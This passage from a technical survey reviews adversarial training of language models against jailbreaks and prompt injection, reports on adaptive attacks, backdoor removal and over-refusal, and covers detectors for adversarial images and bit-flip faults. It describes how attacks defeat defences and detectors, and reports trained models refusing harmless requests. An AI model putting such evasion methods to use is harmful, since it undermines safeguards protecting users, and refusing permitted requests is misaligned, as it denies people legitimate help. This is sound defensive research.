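With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 possible suffixes of 20 tokens. The best-known search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to propose token swaps and then tests them. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), GCG normally takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries per suffix. In *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), it took 20 minutes per prompt on an A100 graphics card for a model with 7 billion weights.

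The adversarial training method R2D2 saves time by keeping a pool of 180 attack prompts and improving them as the model trains. Each training step takes eight prompts from the pool and runs five search steps on each. Searching from scratch for eight prompts at each of the 500 training steps would have taken about 1,300 GPU-hours, whereas the whole R2D2 run took 128.

GCG succeeded against the resulting 7-billion-weight R2D2 model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models then available. The improvement was smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. On MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, the R2D2 model scored 6.0 and a comparable ordinary model 6.5.

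### Perturbing embeddings

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. These numbers can be changed slightly, so projected gradient descent works on them much as it does on pixels. The altered embeddings usually match no real token, but researchers hope that a model trained to withstand them will also withstand hostile text.

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, tested this with a method called CAT. Each training example has a harmful request x, a safe answer y ("Sorry, I can't do that") and a harmful answer ŷ. The attack looks for the shift δ that makes the harmful answer most likely:

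δ = arg max of log f(ŷ | x + δ′), subject to ‖δ′ᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε for every token i

Here f(ŷ | x) is the probability that the model gives answer ŷ to request x. Training then minimises the average of

−½ log f(y | x + δ) + ½ log f(ŷ | x + δ) − log f(yᵤ | xᵤ)

The first term makes the refusal more likely under attack, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The third uses ordinary conversations (xᵤ, yᵤ) to keep the model useful, since a model that refused everything would do very well on the other two. The second term can fall without limit. Cutting the harmful answer's probability from 1% to 0.01% lowers its logarithm by 4.6 but hardly changes what the model does, so CAT gives almost no weight to gains beyond a cut-off.

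A variant called CAPO replaces the ordinary conversations with a penalty for drifting from the model's original answers. Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that R2D2 takes 299 times as much computation as CAPO, and their figures imply about 700 times as much as CAT. Both ratios assume 2,000 training steps for R2D2, and would be about a quarter as large with the 500 steps that Mazeika and colleagues report.

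The table shows results before and after training, using 40 harmful requests. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

| Model and method | GCG success | PAIR success | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 25% → 5% | 40% → 40% | 69.4% → 67.3% | 8.1 → 7.4 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 25% → 0% | 40% → 0% | 69.4% → 67.2% | 8.1 → 7.5 |
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 70% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 38.9% → 38.3% | 5.8 → 4.6 |
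| Mistral 7B, CAT | 87.5% → 17.5% | 90% → 77.5% | 54.3% → 50.7% | 6.7 → 5.8 |

Robustness to altered embeddings carries over to text, but unevenly. Mistral 7B remained almost as vulnerable to PAIR after training as before. The Phi-3-Mini model trained with CAPO completely resisted both attacks in the table, but another attack succeeded against it 17.5% of the time. The perturbations account for the gains, because the same CAPO training without them lowered GCG's success rate on Gemma by only 2.5 percentage points.

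### Perturbing hidden activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies the perturbation deeper in the network, to the activations passed between layers. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) reason that these activations represent more abstract features than the input, so one perturbation may stand in for many wordings. They perturb four layers spread through the network, each with its own budget, to make a chosen harmful answer more likely.

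In one experiment, Llama 3 8B was trained with a combination of latent adversarial training (LAT), embedding perturbations and ordinary refusal training, then tested against six attacks. The success rate of the attack that had worked best on the original model fell from 48.8% to 6.8%, GCG's from 19.7% to 0.9%, and PAIR's from 8.9% to 3.3%. Refusal training alone raised PAIR's success rate to 14.3%. The combined training lowered the model's MMLU score from 63.8% to 61.3%.

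LAT typically needs 500 to 4,500 harmful examples and at least 150,000 harmless ones, according to *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026). The paper's method applies the same kind of perturbation to 66 statements about personality traits, none of which mentions harm.

### Combining text and embeddings

The 2024 methods look much weaker when an attacker can try several attacks on each request. *MixAT* (2025) counts a model as failing on a request if any of seven approaches, from asking directly to running GCG, gets a harmful answer. By this measure, the R2D2 model failed on 77.5% of requests. Among Llama 3 8B models, one retrained with CAT failed on 82.5%, and the LAT model that Sheshadri's team released failed on 40%.

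During training, MixAT perturbs the embeddings of harmful requests. In half of the batches, it first rewords the requests persuasively.

| Model | Broken by at least one attack | Harmless requests answered | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 100% → 15% | 98.8% → 74.0% | 56.2% → 55.8% | 6.1 → 5.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 90% → 25% | 98.0% → 40.0% | 60.8% → 59.1% | 7.3 → 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% → 15% | 99.2% → 40.4% | 77.7% → 75.6% | 8.5 → 6.2 |
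| Qwen2.5 32B | 100% → 7.5% | 98.8% → 47.2% | 81.1% → 80.7% | 8.5 → 7.0 |

Training the largest of these models cost about $53, compared with $192 for R2D2 on a 7-billion-weight model. It is important to update the attacks as the model changes during training. Generating all of MixAT's attacks in advance, using the original Llama 3 8B, raised the share of requests for which an attack succeeded from 25% to 52.5%.

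All these percentages come from 40 requests and depend on how each team runs its attacks. PAIR broke the same released R2D2 model on 60% of requests in Xhonneux and colleagues' tests, but on only 7.5% in the MixAT tests. Most tests sample only one answer per prompt. When the MixAT team sampled ten, the chance of at least one harmful answer rose as the sampling became more random, though the average success rate barely changed.

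Researchers have begun to explain theoretically why such training generalises. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 result that training on short suffixes protects against quadratically longer ones, so doubling the training length would roughly quadruple the length covered. For training on perturbed embeddings, *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses a simplified language model and derives a bound on the error under text attacks. The bound shrinks as the embedding perturbations used in training grow.

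### Refusing harmless requests

The clearest drawback of adversarial training in the MixAT table is over-refusal. Three of the four trained models refused more than half of the harmless requests, which came from XSTest, a set of 250 designed to reveal this problem. MMLU barely detects it because testers usually run MMLU without the chat format, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. When Xhonneux and colleagues added that format, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 exam questions, while the ordinary Zephyr model refused none.

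The R2D2 model also refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" Its harmful training prompts were mostly blunt commands, and it had apparently learned to refuse that phrasing. Developers' own tests can miss this kind of failure. Sheshadri's team found that their Llama 3 model answered 99.8% of the harmless requests they had generated, but in the MixAT tests the released model answered only 63.6% of those in XSTest.

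A model that refuses more is not necessarily safer. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audited 21 models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of the harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones.

It may therefore be possible to reduce over-refusal without giving up protection. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that models are most likely to refuse a harmless request when it resembles the cues they learned to refuse in safety training. Adding harmless examples that match those cues substantially reduced over-refusal and preserved the defence against jailbreaks. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) instead trains models to reason through unsafe readings of a request without basing the answer on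 them.

### Training against another model

Much recent work trains a second language model to write the attacks. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), the attacker and defender learn together, and the defender stays nearly as useful as the original model. Self-RedTeam, an earlier method of this kind, often made the defender noticeably less useful. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reports a defender that answers more XSTest requests than the defenders from both earlier methods, though it is less robust than the 2025 defender on two of four test sets. It was more robust when trained against an attacker with 14 billion weights than against one with 7 billion.

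Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both described using adversarial training on their own products. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on injections that its automated attackers had found, paired with answers that ignored the injection and completed the user's task. They then ran three attacks from scratch against the new model in an email scenario and a calendar scenario. The attacks' average success rate across the six combinations fell from 89% on Gemini 2.0 to 42% on Gemini 2.5. Individual results ranged from 0% to 94.6%, and some of the difference may come from other changes between the two models.

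Reusing old attacks would have made adversarial training look much more effective. On 1,799 prompts with injections optimised against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%. Shi and colleagues say they would have drawn the wrong conclusion from that test alone.

They saw no noticeable loss of general ability and dispute the common view that adversarial training always makes a model worse. Ability may be easier to preserve when training against prompt injection than against jailbreaks, because the right response is to continue the user's task rather than refuse. They still call the training necessary but not sufficient. In the scenario with 94.6% attack success, giving the model a written warning about private data cut the rate to 6.2%. The same warning had held the rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so most of the protection in that scenario seems to come from the warning.

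OpenAI trains its agents against an automated attacker, "prioritizing the attacks where the target agents currently fail" (OpenAI, quoted in ITPro). After internal testing uncovered a new class of prompt injections, the company released a security update to its ChatGPT Atlas browser that included a newly adversarially trained model.

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe the latest of these attackers. In each round of training, GPT-Red receives a goal and one place it may edit, such as a single search result. It tries drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack, which receives no reward if it breaks the rules. The defender is rewarded for both resisting the attack and finishing the original task, so refusing everything is a poor strategy. Training against many different defenders keeps GPT-Red from specialising in the quirks of one.

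This training used about as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs. GPT-Red found working attacks on every earlier GPT-5 model and succeeded in more test scenarios than human testers. OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6, and used its weaker predecessors to train each production model from GPT-5.2 onwards. Wallace and colleagues report high robustness for GPT-5.6 but write that robustness "remains far from solved". OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved (Fortune, 2025).

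### What adaptive attacks found

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, adapting their methods to each one and using a large amount of computing power. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

Three of the 12 defences rely on training with adversarial examples. MetaSecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a fixed set of prompt injections, but the adaptive attack reached 96%. Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, failed on 100% of the HarmBench requests tested, and StruQ, another defence against injections, failed in every case. More than 500 people also took part in a contest to break some of the defences. On a subset of the scenarios, an automated search succeeded in 69%, and the participants collectively succeeded in all.

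Nasr and colleagues blame the failures on training against fixed or weak attacks, and argue that only attacks optimised inside the training loop have given meaningful robustness. The MixAT experiment with attacks generated in advance supports this argument. Nasr and colleagues did not evaluate R2D2, CAT, LAT or MixAT, which do update their attacks during training, so their results don't show how those methods would fare against an equally determined attacker.

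Recent commercial models resist most automated jailbreaks, but newer models aren't always more resistant. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) ran the same two attacks on three Anthropic models. The success rate was 2.72% on Fable 5, 5.76% on the older Opus 4.8 and 8.19% on the newer Fable 5.1. Most successful jailbreaks came from attacks that adapted to the model's answers, while fixed methods of disguising a request almost never worked.

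### Removed or only suppressed

Researchers disagree about whether adversarial training removes a harmful capability or only makes it harder to elicit. Sheshadri and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for both views.

Their evidence that LAT can remove harmful behaviour comes from backdoors. They took five models that other researchers had trained to behave harmfully whenever a secret trigger appeared in the prompt, and tried to undo this without knowing the trigger. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way to train on pairs of better and worse answers, did little, but adding LAT worked on all five. For one model, a safety score for answers given with the trigger present rose from −6.95 to −1.27 after DPO, and to 2.78 after DPO with LAT. The model trained with both scored 3.92 without the trigger, so the trigger still had some effect, but far less than before.

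The evidence for suppression comes from attempts by Sheshadri's team to make a model forget hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. The team then retrained the model on two examples, up to 20 times over. On average, this restored 74.7% of the lost test performance for methods without latent adversarial training (LAT) and 59.9% for methods with it. Two examples can't teach the answers to a broad exam, so most of the knowledge must have survived. The team also cites work by Hubinger and colleagues in which adversarial training strengthened a backdoor instead of removing it.

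Both results could be right, because a backdoor is a narrow behavior added late in training, while knowledge of biology comes from a vast amount of text and is probably harder to remove. Sheshadri and colleagues say only that their results support removal without confirming it, and they tested no model with more than 10 billion weights. Whether a capability is removed or only hard to elicit matters most when a developer releases the weights, because anyone who has them can retrain the model. An attacker who can only send prompts to a company's server can't do that, so making a capability hard to elicit still offers some protection.

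## Training a network to recognise faults and attacks

A network that cannot withstand a perturbation may still detect it. A classifier that flags a suspicious image can withhold its prediction or pass the image to a person, and a system that finds damaged weights can repair them and run the input again.

Designers can give the network an extra output that means "something is wrong", train a second network to watch the first, or include weights that an attacker is likely to alter, so that the alteration reveals the attack. A design's detection rate is the share of perturbed cases it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases it flags.

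### Detecting adversarial images

A designer can add an eleventh class to a ten-class digit classifier and train the network to put adversarial images in it, or leave the classifier alone and train a separate network to tell natural images from adversarial ones. Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested both designs on MNIST in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. When the attacker knew nothing about the defence and attacked only the original classifier, the extra class caught 98.5% of the adversarial images and the separate network caught 98%.

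Both designs failed once the attacker knew about them. To attack the separate network, Carlini and Wagner merged it with the classifier into one function with eleven outputs. The first ten are the classifier's scores, and the eleventh is

(D + 1) × the highest of the ten scores

where D is the detector's score, which is positive when it flags the image. If the highest class score is 8 and D is 0.5, the eleventh output is 12, so "adversarial" wins. If D is −0.5, the eleventh output is 4 and the ordinary class wins. A standard gradient attack on this combined function finds images that fool the classifier and the detector together. It succeeded every time, as did a direct attack on the network with the extra class. The average ℓ2 change that the attacker needed rose only from 2.05 to 2.31 with the separate network, and to 2.26 with the extra class.

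On CIFAR-10, catching 70% of adversarial images meant flagging 40% of normal ones, even when the attacker ignored the detector.

Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten detectors they studied. Against an attacker who knew the defence, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Many detectors had learned to recognise traces of particular attacks that other attacks may not leave.

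### Turning a detector into a classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a theoretical reason to expect such failures. It treats a detector as a classifier that may also reject an input. The detector is robust on an image x at distance ε if it classifies x correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every image within ε of x. A detector that rejects everything is not robust under this definition, because it also rejects x.

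Tramèr proved that anyone who has such a detector can build an ordinary classifier, with no option to reject, that is robust at ε/2. The classifier receives an image x̂, which an attacker may have moved by up to ε/2 from the original x:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a class, return that class.
2. If it rejects x̂, search the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return the class it gives that image.
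3. If the detector rejects them all, guess.

On an image where the detector is robust, the search always finds something, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search may come across some other image x′ first, but

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so x′ is also within ε of the original, where the detector never accepts an image and gives it the wrong class. The class it returns is therefore correct.

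For example, a single colour value is 120 and the budget is 8. An attacker raises the value to 124, and the detector rejects it. The search covers 120 to 128 and might find that the detector accepts 127. Since 127 is within 8 of 120, its class must be right.

Error-correcting codes work in a similar way. If a sender sends every bit three times, the receiver can detect two errors, because it takes three to turn 000 into 111, but it can correct only one.

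The classifier is far too slow to use. With ε = 8/255, it would have to search about 10^2931 images, because each of the 3,072 colour values has nine possible settings.

Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 becomes a detector robust at ε if it rejects every input within ε/2 of one it classifies differently. This search is also slow, and the detector rejects clean images close to a decision boundary, so its clean accuracy is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy.

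### What a strong detection claim implies

Strong detection at ε therefore implies that a classifier with the same robust accuracy exists at ε/2. That classifier would be slow, but this doesn't make the result much more plausible. Tramèr points out that there is no known way to gain robustness from extra computation at test time, and that a shortage of data seems to limit robust classifiers more. His construction needs no more data than the detector did. A report of strong detection therefore implies either an unreported breakthrough in robust classification or a measurement error.

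A reader can check a claim by adding up the detector's error rates:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 100% − false alarms − missed attacks − ordinary errors

One CIFAR-10 detector had a false-alarm rate of 20%, missed 19% of attacks and misclassified 5% of clean images, all at an ℓ2 distance of 4. These results imply that a classifier exists with at least 56% robust accuracy at a distance of 2, whereas the best known classifier reached 10% at that distance.

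Tramèr made this comparison for 14 published detectors, and the results reported for 12 of them implied a classifier better than any that existed. One paper reported success on MNIST at an ℓ2 distance of 8.9, which is larger than the average distance from an MNIST image to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed to change an image that much can replace one digit with another. Most of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks that took no account of the detector.

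Robust classifiers have improved since then, so the accuracy claimed for a detector now has to be higher to look suspicious. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is about 75%, and a claim of 90% for a detector at 16/255 would still imply a very large advance. Weak testing also remains common. For example, Nasr and colleagues broke language-model defences in 2025 that had been weakly tested.

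The theory fits the results well when both the classifier and the detector have proven guarantees. One classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% against perturbations of up to 4/255, and the best certified detector had 37% against perturbations of up to 8/255. However, the theorem does not prove that any particular detector fails. It also does not apply to stickers and other patches, because the usual measure of a patch's size does not obey the triangle inequality used in the proof.

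### Planted weights

Altered weights should be easier to detect than altered images, because the defender knows the correct weights but has no original image to compare with. The main difficulty is checking millions of weights.

In *NeuroPots*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2023) plant weak points in the network, called honey neurons, and monitor them. They chose this over checking only the layers that attackers prefer because those layers change with the images an attacker uses to compute gradients. When they ran a 20-flip attack on a ResNet-20 three times with different images, no layer was hit in all three runs.

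The bit search described earlier ranks weights by gradient. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the activation of the neuron that feeds it, so enlarging that activation moves the weight up the attacker's list. In the version that needs no retraining, the designer multiplies a neuron's activation o by a factor γ and divides its outgoing weights by γ, which leaves the result unchanged:

(w/γ) × (γo) = wo

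If a bit flip then adds Δw to the stored weight, the result becomes

(w/γ + Δw) × (γo) = wo + γΔw·o

With o = 0.5 and Δw = 0.1, the flip shifts an ordinary neuron's contribution by 0.05. With γ = 4, the flip shifts a honey neuron's contribution by 0.2, so the attacker's search is more likely to choose the honey neuron. A second version briefly retrains the network to create the weak points.

While the network runs, a checksum (a short number computed from the stored values) shows whether any honey weight has changed, and the software restores any changed weights from a backup in protected memory. In a ResNet-34, only about 0.5% of the weights need checking. The defence adds 0.69 milliseconds to a 14-millisecond run and 99 KB to a 22 MB network.

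Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows the exact positions of the honey neurons bypasses the defence completely. This is a serious weakness, because the attacker they assume can already read every weight and only has to work out which ones belong to honey neurons.

*Crossfire* (Kummer, Moustafa and colleagues, 2025) works with graph neural networks, which process linked items such as the atoms in a molecule, and adds hashes to cover the rest of the network. A hash is a fixed-length number that changes if the data change. A hash of each layer shows whether anything has changed, and hashes of its rows and columns show where. The software restores honey weights from the backup, corrects individual bits in values that are out of range, and sets any other damaged weight to zero. It then recomputes the layer hash to check, without test data, whether the layer is back to its original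 state.

Crossfire sets a network's smallest weights to zero in advance, because setting a damaged weight to zero would normally leave an error. Attackers often target weights near zero, and if they damage one that Crossfire had already set to zero, resetting it restores it exactly. In 2,160 experiments with up to 55 bit flips, Crossfire was 21.8% more likely than earlier defences to restore the whole network. An attacker can avoid the zeroed weights, but the remaining flips do less damage.

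### Detectors for faults anywhere in the network

*ESupNNet* (Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso, 2026) and *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) train a detector on examples of damaged networks and leave the protected network unchanged. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) and *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) involve no training, and engineers can add them to a finished language model. *LM-Fix* is mainly for detecting and repairing damage, while *BitFlipScope* is mainly for finding the damaged part.

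| System | Trained? | Detection | False alarms | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESupNNet | Yes | 91–95% of wrong answers caused by one flip | 3–12% | 0.3–1.1% more weights |
| BARE-AI | Yes | Up to 98% accuracy on image networks, 74–95% on language models | About 3–4% in most image tests | Under 3% more energy, under 4% more chip area, about 10% more time |
| LM-Fix | No | 91–99.8% of single flips | Exact comparison with a stored result | 1–7.7% more time |
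| BitFlipScope | No | Correct block in all eight single-fault tests | None on an undamaged model | Two to eight test passes per block |

ESupNNet's second network takes as input only the scores that an image classifier gives to each class, and learns to recognise inconsistencies among them. In one example, a bit flip made a digit classifier misclassify a 5 as a 7. The score for 6 was among the highest, although it is usually the lowest when the undamaged classifier is given a real 7.

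ESupNNet's false alarms are a bigger problem than the table suggests, because Cano-Páez and colleagues tested it on data in which half the answers were wrong. On a ResNet-50, it detects 92.3% of wrong answers and has a false-alarm rate of 3.8%. If faults spoiled one answer in 1,000, then out of 100,000 answers it would catch 92 of the 100 spoiled ones and flag about 3,800 good ones, so only about one alarm in 42 would be real. The test data also left out images that the undamaged classifier gets wrong, and these might raise further alarms.

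The recommended response to an alarm is to reload the weights and run the image again. That may be acceptable for a drone about to crash, but it takes a lot of time and computation if it happens every few seconds. With no faults, adding ESupNNet lowered the measured accuracy of a MobileNetV3 on CIFAR-10 from 93.21% to 87.16%. Accuracy did not fall on ImageNet, where the second network receives 1,000 scores instead of ten.

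BARE-AI records statistics for each layer, such as the share of activations near zero, and compares them with stored values from the undamaged network. It detects bit flips in the exponent of a floating-point weight with 95–98% accuracy. Accuracy falls to 70–75% for flips in the fraction bits, but those do much less harm.

Rahaman and colleagues also tried attacks whose flips were chosen to keep these statistics normal, and still detected them with at least 93.8% accuracy. This is a better test than most of the image detectors received, although the defence's designers ran it themselves. The accuracy figures are for a large detector running in software, while the overheads in the table are for a much smaller one designed to fit on the chip.

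### Checking a model with a known answer

LM-Fix feeds a fixed test input through the language model after each user's prompt and compares the final layer's output with a stored copy. Any difference means something has changed, and the software can then hold back the answer, repair the model and run the prompt again.

The check caught more flips when the test input was longer. With one token, it caught between 8% and 48% of single-bit flips, depending on the model. With 200 tokens it caught at least 91%, and with 1,000 at least 96.8%, but the longest test slowed one model by 28.9%. The flips it missed were mostly in the lowest bits, where they had no meaningful effect on perplexity. It also detected every tested case of two published attacks that remove a model's safety restrictions by flipping 5 to 25 bits.

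Karamat and colleagues object that a single fixed test input may leave parts of the model inactive, and an attacker could flip bits there. LM-Fix's high detection rates for random flips do not rule this out, because an attacker who knows the test input can search for flips that leave its result unchanged.

### Finding and repairing the damage

LM-Fix repairs a layer using stored results from several test inputs. Suppose two weights, a and b, are damaged, and the stored results give the equations a + 2b = 8 and 3a + b = 9. The only solution is a = 2 and b = 3. LM-Fix treats the stored bit patterns as integers to avoid rounding errors. It can restore up to 50 weights per layer, uses 1.9–5% more memory, and is over 100 times faster than reloading the model.

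BitFlipScope can work even when nobody has kept a clean copy or any stored results. A language model consists of a stack of blocks, each of which adds something to the values passing through:

hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + αᵢFᵢ(hᵢ)

Here hᵢ is the input to block i, Fᵢ is what the block computes, and αᵢ is normally 1. The software changes αᵢ for one block at a time, to values between 0.6 and 1.4, and measures how much the loss changes on a set of exam questions. The loss changes far more when the block is damaged. Raising αᵢ for that block makes the model worse, and lowering it makes the model better.

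The repair is to set α to zero for the damaged block, which removes its contribution. One flip had lowered a 3-billion-weight Llama model's MMLU score from 61% to 3.2%, and removing the block raised it to 51%. For an 8-billion-weight model, the score fell from 69% to 3.9% and recovered to 56%. Replacing the damaged weights from a clean copy restored the full score every time. The single-fault tests covered only four blocks in each model, all chosen because flips there do great harm, so they provide little evidence about milder damage.

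BARE-AI uses a simpler rule to repair weights. In a layer that looks damaged, it replaces any weight far from the layer's average with that average. This suits bit flips in the exponent, which create enormous values. A ResNet-18 that had fallen from 69.8% to 0.1% accuracy recovered to 67.4%. Llama-3.2-1B fell from 67.3% to 22% under attack and recovered only to 27%. Rahaman and colleagues attribute this weak recovery to errors building up through the model's many layers.

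The rule also works poorly against flipped signs. After 100 sign flips in the largest weights of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the repair raised accuracy from 29.3% to 46.9%, about half the original 93.1%. Flipping the sign of a floating-point weight leaves its magnitude unchanged, so if the layer's average is near zero, the rule cannot distinguish a flipped weight from a large unflipped one.

### Exact checks of stored weights

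An ordinary checksum detects changes in stored weights more reliably than any of these detectors. A 32-bit CRC checksum always catches a single flipped bit and misses random corruption about once in 4.3 billion cases. It needs no training and gives no false alarms as long as the check itself works.

Very short checksums are less reliable. RADAR, an earlier defence, keeps only two or three bits for each group of weights, so many versions of a group share the same checksum. When it finds a mismatch, it sets the whole group to zero, which also erases the undamaged weights.

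An attacker can defeat even a 32-bit CRC by choosing extra bit flips that cancel the change in the checksum. A keyed hash prevents this because its value also depends on a secret key. An attacker without the key has no known practical way to alter the weights and produce a matching hash. The key and the checking software must be out of the attacker's reach, which is hard to guarantee against someone with full control of the machine.

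Rahaman and colleagues argue that their monitor scales better than error-correcting codes. In a 127-bit block, each additional error that a standard code can correct takes up to seven more check bits, whereas the monitor's overhead is the same for one flip or 100. This is a good argument against using codes to repair heavy damage, but it does not apply when the goal is only to detect errors, since a hash also stays the same length no matter how many bits an attacker flips.

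Computing a hash requires reading every weight, which means 14 GB for a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights. Checking less often saves time but leaves the network exposed for longer between checks. Tahmasivand and colleagues consider longer intervals safe partly because GPUHammer needed about 30 hours per memory bank to produce a useful bit flip. GPUThor has since found thousands of times as many flips per gigabyte, which weakens that argument.

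Checking hashes of the weights does not detect attacks that leave the weights unchanged, such as adversarial images. *BitShield* found that existing bit-flip defences also do not protect networks compiled into standalone programs, because attackers can target parts of the program other than the weights.

A hash of the weights also cannot reveal a fault in the computation itself. LM-Fix can catch a fault that persists, such as a corrupted value in the processor's cache, but its test runs after the model has produced the answer, when a brief glitch that spoiled the answer may be gone. Detecting such a glitch requires a monitor that checks the computation as it runs. ESupNNet and BARE-AI do this, although their tests used damaged weights, not brief glitches.

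## What the training costs

A detector can protect a network without changing it, but robust training changes the network's weights and therefore its outputs on ordinary inputs. The resulting loss in ordinary performance depends on the threat. Training on random bit flips raised a CIFAR-10 network's error on clean inputs by only 0.3 percentage points. Adversarially trained language models, however, often refuse harmless requests, and image classifiers trained for provable robustness usually lose more clean accuracy than any others. Researchers have measured these side effects most thoroughly for image classifiers trained on adversarial inputs.

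### Lost clean accuracy

Papers on robust training normally report the defended network's clean and robust accuracy, but seldom an ordinary network's accuracy for comparison. Bunzel's VanillaBench compares 186 networks from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary ones. The last three columns show how many percentage points lower the robust networks' clean accuracy was on average.

| Test | Robust networks | Mean clean accuracy | Behind the same or a similar design | Behind the median ordinary network | Behind the best ordinary network |
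|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 7.6 | 11.4 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 3.5 | 7.1 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 17.5 | 24.3 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 17.9 |

A loss of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 means that the network makes about 12.5 mistakes per 100 clean images instead of 5.

Comparing a specially trained network with an ordinary one of matching design comes closest to isolating the effect of the training. Comparing it with the best ordinary network is more useful to a buyer who can choose any design, but the difference then also includes the disadvantages of older or smaller networks. The choice of comparison matters most on ImageNet, where the accuracy of published ordinary networks ranges from 38.1% to 91.0%.

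Only 90 of the matches use exactly the same design. For the other 94, Bunzel had to use a related network, such as a WideResNet-40-8 in place of a WideResNet-70-16. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks from 17.5 to 14.0 points, but only ten networks remain. The two CIFAR-10 gaps grow slightly, to 7.9 and 4.0, and the ImageNet gap stays the same because all its matches were exact. The ordinary scores come from earlier papers and code libraries, so the two networks in a pair may have had different training data or settings. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 networks in the ℓ∞ test used extra data, which probably makes the accuracy lost to robust training look smaller than it is.

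These averages include many early networks, and the newest network in the study is from 2024. The ten most robust networks in each test have a smaller gap, trailing the best ordinary network by 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget and by 13.1 on ImageNet. Wu and colleagues' large Vision Transformer, trained with 50 million generated images, trails the best ordinary network on CIFAR-10 by only 3.7 points, less than any of the 98 networks in Bunzel's ℓ∞ test.

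### A task where the loss is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task on which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust, however much data it learns from. Each example belongs to class +1 or −1. Its first input equals the class 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. The other d inputs are random numbers with standard deviation 1 and mean η for class +1 or −η for class −1, where η is very small.

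Each of these weak inputs alone is almost useless for predicting the class, but their average predicts it very well. If d is 10,000 and η is 0.03, the average is typically within 0.01 of 0.03 or −0.03. Its sign matches the class 99.9% of the time, so it is more reliable than the first input.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, or 0.06, can shift all 10,000 weak inputs towards the wrong class. For an example of class +1, their average moves from around 0.03 to around −0.03, and its sign is wrong 99.9% of the time. This budget is too small to turn the first input from 1 into −1, so a classifier that uses only the first input has 95% accuracy with or without an attack.

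Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier escapes this conflict by combining the inputs more cleverly. If its clean error is δ, its robust accuracy is at most 19δ. The reasoning is easy to follow for a classifier with 99% clean accuracy and 1,000 examples:

1. In 50 of the examples, the first input has the wrong sign. The classifier makes at most 10 mistakes in total, so it gets at least 40 of these 50 right by following the weak inputs.
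2. The attacker shifts the weak inputs in the other 950 examples, so that they look just like those 50, with the first input pointing one way and the weak inputs the other.
3. The classifier cannot tell the difference and still follows the weak inputs at least 80% of the time. It now gets at most 20% of the 950 right, which is 190.
4. If all 10 of its mistakes were among the original 50, it gets those 50 wrong under attack, because both kinds of input now point to the wrong class. Its robust accuracy is 19%. Spreading the mistakes differently only lowers this figure.

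The limit on robust accuracy is 95% at 95% clean accuracy and 76% at 96%. Raising clean accuracy from 95% to 99% lowers the limit by 76 points, to 19%.

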